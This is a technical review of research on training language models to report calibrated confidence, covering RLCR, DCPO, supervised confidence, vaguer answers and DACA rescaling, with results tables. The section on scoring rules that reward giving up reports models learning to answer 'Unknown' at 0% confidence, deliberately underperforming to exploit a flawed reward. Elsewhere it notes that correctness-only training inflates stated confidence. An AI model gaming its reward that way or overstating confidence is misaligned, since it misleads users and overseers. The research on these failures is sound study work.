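Suppose a model states confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

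$$p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The stated confidence $c$ appears only in the last term, which is zero when $c = p$ and grows as $c moves away from $p$ in either direction. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, and 0.20 if it states either 100% or 20%.

The reward also still favors the answer most likely to be right. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, so an answer with a 60% chance scores 0.36 and one with a 30% chance scores only 0.09. Squared error without the correctness term would remove that incentive. An honest 60% would then score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, the maximum.

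*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) derives the same best confidence for a version that weights the two terms differently. It stresses that the objective encourages the model to state this confidence but doesn't guarantee that it will. Limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar questions can leave the trained model miscalibrated.

### Results with the combined reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They used GRPO to train the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which had to reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. It trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed.

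| Version | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had a far lower ECE than training for correctness alone, but its accuracy was about one point lower. This test may overstate the method's benefit, because a missing paragraph is an unusually clear sign of a doubtful answer. On the six other tests, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge, RLCR was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, but its ECE was still large, at 0.21. When the model gave several contradictory answers to one of these questions, its confidence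 in them often added up to more than 100%.

The separate classifier, another 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict which answers were right, came close to RLCR but requires running two models.

Rewarding correctness alone raised the model's stated confidence, even though the reward involved no raters or teacher and the model wasn't asked to state a confidence during training or scored on one. After training, its ECE equalled its error rate, so it must have stated nearly 100% almost every time. The base model's average can't have been above about 93% on either set of tests, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Sharpening could explain the rise if the base model's most common stated confidence was already close to 100%.

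The new reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and its responses were less than half as long.

Damani and colleagues also trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). Adding a short supervised stage before RLCR, using analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, lowered the ECE to 0.08 but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

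### The dispute over accuracy

Damani and colleagues prove that calibration does not reduce accuracy at the optimum. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that calibration and accuracy still conflict during training. Its proof treats each possible response as having a fixed confidence and assumes that right responses have higher confidence on average. An overconfident model can then lower its average confidence only by giving fewer high-confidence responses, which are more often right.

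Suppose a model states 95% confidence in half of its responses and is right in 70% of them, and states 75% confidence in the other half and is right in 40% of them. Its average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 55%. If only 30% of its responses are the 95% kind, average confidence falls to 81%, but accuracy also falls, to 49%.

The model could instead keep its answers and state 70% and 40%, which would remove the error without changing its accuracy. The proof and the theorem are therefore compatible. The conflict comes from how training reaches the optimum, because a single reward for the whole response affects both the answer's tokens and the confidence number.

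RLCR's reward also has a weakness on hard questions. At confidence $c$, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

$$\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - \big[-c^2\big] = 2c$$

A correct answer earns 1.8 more reward than an incorrect one at 90% confidence, but only 0.2 more at 10%. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, a model that states low confidence therefore gets little extra reward for being right.

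The study's own method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target combines the result of that response with the success rate across all eight attempts at the question, which is a less noisy guide to the question's difficulty than a single result. The table shows averages for Qwen3 8B on five mathematics tests and three programming tests.

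| Version | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE of stated confidence, mathematics | Accuracy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 44.2% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 | 51.4% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% |

DCPO and RLCR were about equally well calibrated in mathematics, but DCPO was more accurate. RLCR's accuracy was one point below GRPO's average of 57.4% when the GRPO model had to state its confidence, and four points below GRPO's average of 60.4% when the model only had to answer.

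Most of the loss in accuracy was on hard problems, as the formula above suggests. On MATH-500, where both methods were right about 90% of the time, RLCR was within 0.2 points of GRPO's answer-only score. On a 2024 competition, it scored 32.8% against GRPO's 42.5%, but the competition had only 30 problems, so the difference is about three problems. On programming tests, it scored 1.3 points lower on the easiest and 3 to 5 points lower on the other two.

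An ablation supports separating the rewards. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy in mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and its ECE doubled to 0.258.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in DCPO. The method's confidence reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and its target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. The average distance is smallest at the median target, so the model earns the most reward by stating 80%. With squared distance, it would earn the most by stating 60%.

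Tan and colleagues also measured how RLCR's reward affects the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B. The model was less accurate than with a reward for correctness alone in nine of ten comparisons, but only by about one point on average and two at most. RLCR's reward therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, except perhaps on very hard problems.

### Scoring rules that reward giving up

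Tan and colleagues compared many possible rewards, writing $f(c)$ for the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. They trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had found can distort a proper scoring rule. Their theory requires that

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

which makes the true probability the best number to state. It also requires that at the lowest possible confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Otherwise, a model that is unlikely to be right can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%.

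RLCR's reward only just meets the second condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the squared error counts double, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1. With a logarithmic penalty, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 3B on questions from the modified HotpotQA and on the easiest problems of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

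| Reward | Giving up pays if the chance of being right is below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
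| Squared error only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models trained with the flawed rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy generally suffered most where the model was least likely to be right, but the thresholds don't predict the loss exactly. According to the thresholds, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty should have answered "Unknown" to almost all the hard problems in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, but its accuracy fell only from 32% to 27%. Reducing the weight of the penalty to 0.19 avoided the problem on all the datasets.

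Among rewards that meet both conditions, the main practical difference was whether the remaining error was overconfidence or underconfidence. Squared error penalizes the two equally. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% or 40% instead of 60% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. One alternative gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. Under this reward, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence more tended to state lower confidence. Their accuracy was usually similar, but with this alternative it fell to 33% on the easy DeepMath problems.

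Tan and colleagues also connect such rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, which subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer when the confidence threshold is $t$. Suppose a model that states confidence $c$ answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at the rest. If each threshold has a weight of $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

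and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so training with RLCR is like grading every answer at all thresholds at once.

### Models that never state low confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually states, and many fine-tuned models hardly ever state low ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows how this slows training. If the model states number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that number's score is

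$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $\bar u$ is the model's current average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model chooses between "95%" and "30%". The honest number earns 0.42 more on average. If the model states it a quarter of the time, the push is 0.079. If it states it once in a thousand times, the push is 0.0004, nearly 190 times weaker.

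The three models in the study stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. When the researchers trained one of them, Qwen3 8B, with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model mostly switched between a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, RLCR raised the same model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75, so this problem may depend on the training setup.

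The study's remedy is the supervised stage mentioned earlier, which teaches the model to state a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. As in DCPO, the target confidence for each response combines the model's success rate on the question, here measured over 50 attempts, with whether that response was correct. The researchers sample equally across target values, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%. They train the model on the confidence for every response but on the reasoning only for correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Across 16 tests, starting with this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

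*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* uses a method called CREDO, which reserves one token for high confidence and one for low instead of having the model write a number. The model's confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. Because the software computes this value instead of sampling it, training can adjust it directly.

Sampling the stated number also adds error. If the numbers a model states for one answer average the right value but have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always stated the average. Models trained with RLCR or DCPO, like those trained with GRPO, clustered their confidence on effectively fewer than ten different numbers, whereas CREDO's values covered the full range. The study reports that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared. But CREDO's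 confidence value is a token probability, so users see it only if the software displays it.

### Training on measured confidence

Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when the right answer to every training question is known. For models that choose from a fixed set of options, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that minimising a scoring rule directly then leads to the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is more useful when a developer can find out only whether the chosen answer was right.

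Stated confidence needs a different kind of label, because nobody knows in advance how likely a model is to be right. To measure this, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the share that agreed with the most frequent answer. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give its most frequent answer with that accuracy as its confidence. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three datasets together.

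| Test | In training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | yes | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | yes | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | no | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | no | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | no | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

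Accuracy did not change significantly, as expected when a model is trained on its own most frequent answers. On the new subjects, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in all three cases, but the confidence levels often didn't match the actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, where the original model was already fairly well calibrated, expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled.

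Training the model to state the agreement between its samples directly, without converting it to accuracy, gave about the same AUROC, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40 on the trained subjects. Agreement was therefore enough to teach the model which answers were more doubtful, but it needed marked answers to learn how doubtful they were.

Training a model to state its confidence in single answers did not make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it on that choice did not improve its stated confidence. Training on both tasks lowered GPT-4.1 mini's ECE to between 0.13 and 0.15 on the three new subjects. Steyvers and colleagues found broadly similar results for Llama 3.1 70B, except that it did worse at the choice after training on both tasks than after training on the choice alone.

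*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a similar attempt that failed. The researcher registered the method and criteria for success in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the training set included only questions whose most frequent answer was right. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, the project should have stopped there.

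The filter had removed most of the low confidence targets, so almost every example left in the training set had a high one. In an unplanned second attempt with all 2,000 questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same numbers in random order scored 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format.

Even then, the model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and both were too extreme. Answers at 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy fell about 7.5 points after training, the same drop as without the filter, so training on wrong answers probably wasn't the cause.

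### Giving a less precise answer

A model can also express doubt by giving a less precise answer. If it is unsure which day Einstein was born, it can give the year, 1879. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to do this with the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths. They sampled 20 responses to each question, and the training target was the most precise value that at least 16 supported. If no value had that much support, the target was "I don't know".

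In the table's scoring, a right answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how precise it is. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and declining to answer scores 0.

| Model | Accuracy, dates | Score, dates | Accuracy, places | Score, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 31% → 48% | −0.34 → 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 44% → 32% | −0.12 → 0.05 |
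| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 40% → 65% | −0.19 → 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 59% → 61% | 0.19 → 0.17 |

Accuracy counts a correct year as right, so some of the gain comes from making easier claims. The score accounts for this and improved in seven of eight cases. Ellinger and Groh also tried shortening the original models' answers to one fixed level of precision, such as the year, using the level that scored best on the test. Training did better than this shortening for the three smaller models, but worse for Gemma.

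On types of questions absent from the training data, accuracy rose by 11 to 33 points, and all four models gave vaguer answers more often when their original token probability had been low. But the training could also remove useful caution. In comparisons that ranked declining to answer above answering wrongly, Gemma's original answers won 47% of the time and its new ones won 14%. Most losses occurred when the trained model gave a wrong answer and the original declined. The method also can't correct a false claim that a model repeats in 16 of 20 responses.

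### Rescaling with the base model as a guide

Temperature scaling normally requires labeled answers to find the right temperature. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model instead, since its token probabilities are usually well calibrated. The paper's method, DACA, chooses the temperature at which the fine-tuned model's probabilities best match the base model's, using only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

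The other questions would push the temperature much too high. Suppose the tuned model chooses B, but the base model gives B only 10%. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for B toward 10%, but the top choice among four options can never fall below 25%, so the closest match on that question comes at an infinite temperature. The base model's low probability for B is also a poor guide to whether the tuned model is right, because the tuned model is usually more accurate.

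On MMLU, DACA reduced Gemma 3 12B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with a small set of labeled answers reduced it to 0.097. The base model doesn't have to belong to the same family as the fine-tuned model. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B to calibrate GPT-4o reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

Luo and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B from different training stages. Before rescaling, the ECE on medical questions was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. As in the tests by Huang and colleagues, preference tuning made the model considerably more overconfident, while RLVR changed little. Rescaling with DACA reduced the ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 for all three versions.

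Rescaling can't show which answers are more likely to be right if a model gives every answer the same confidence, and a single correction can't fix errors that differ between subjects. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in both history and law, but is right 80% of the time in history and 50% in law. Lowering its confidence to 65% would close the average gap but leave an error of 15 points in each subject. Luo and colleagues therefore found a separate temperature for each MMLU subject. DACA also can't correct a mistake that the base model is equally sure of. Changing the temperature of the option letters doesn't change what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is.

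### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Needs | Effect on accuracy | On new kinds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | A checker | Usually about one point lower, possibly more on hard problems | Better than before training, but ECE still 0.21 |
| DCPO | A checker and several attempts per question | No loss | Tested only on mathematics and programming |
| Supervised confidence | Marked answers and several attempts per question | No change for GPT-4.1 mini, a loss of 7.5 points for Gemma 3 4B | Ranking improved on all three new subjects, ECE on two |
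| Less precise answers | Several attempts per question and a way to compare levels of precision | Usually higher, partly because the claims are easier | Better for three of four models |
| DACA | A base model, unmarked questions and the tuned model's probabilities | None, because the answers stay the same | Needs a new temperature, but no marked answers |

Several of the methods in earlier sections have lighter requirements. Label smoothing and CogCalib use ordinary training data, and PPO-M and PPO-C use preference data instead of answers labeled right or wrong. CaOPD needs several attempts per question, while the methods by Xiao, Xie and Yaldiz and their colleagues do require labeled answers.

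For multiple-choice questions, DACA needs the fewest resources and carries the least risk, if a well-calibrated base model is available. If users read the confidence in the model's replies, the model has to learn to state it, and the results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest training it on marked answers from as many subjects as possible. A developer already using reinforcement learning with a checker can add a calibration reward with few extra resources. The DCPO results support rewarding the answer and the confidence separately, and the theory supports scoring confidence by squared error rather than plain distance.

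Some of this research comes from companies that build models, but it reveals little about how they train their products. For example, members of Alibaba's Qwen unit helped develop CREDO, but released Qwen models don't necessarily use it. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, the company TypeSafe describes the training of its decision model Jev as "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the details.
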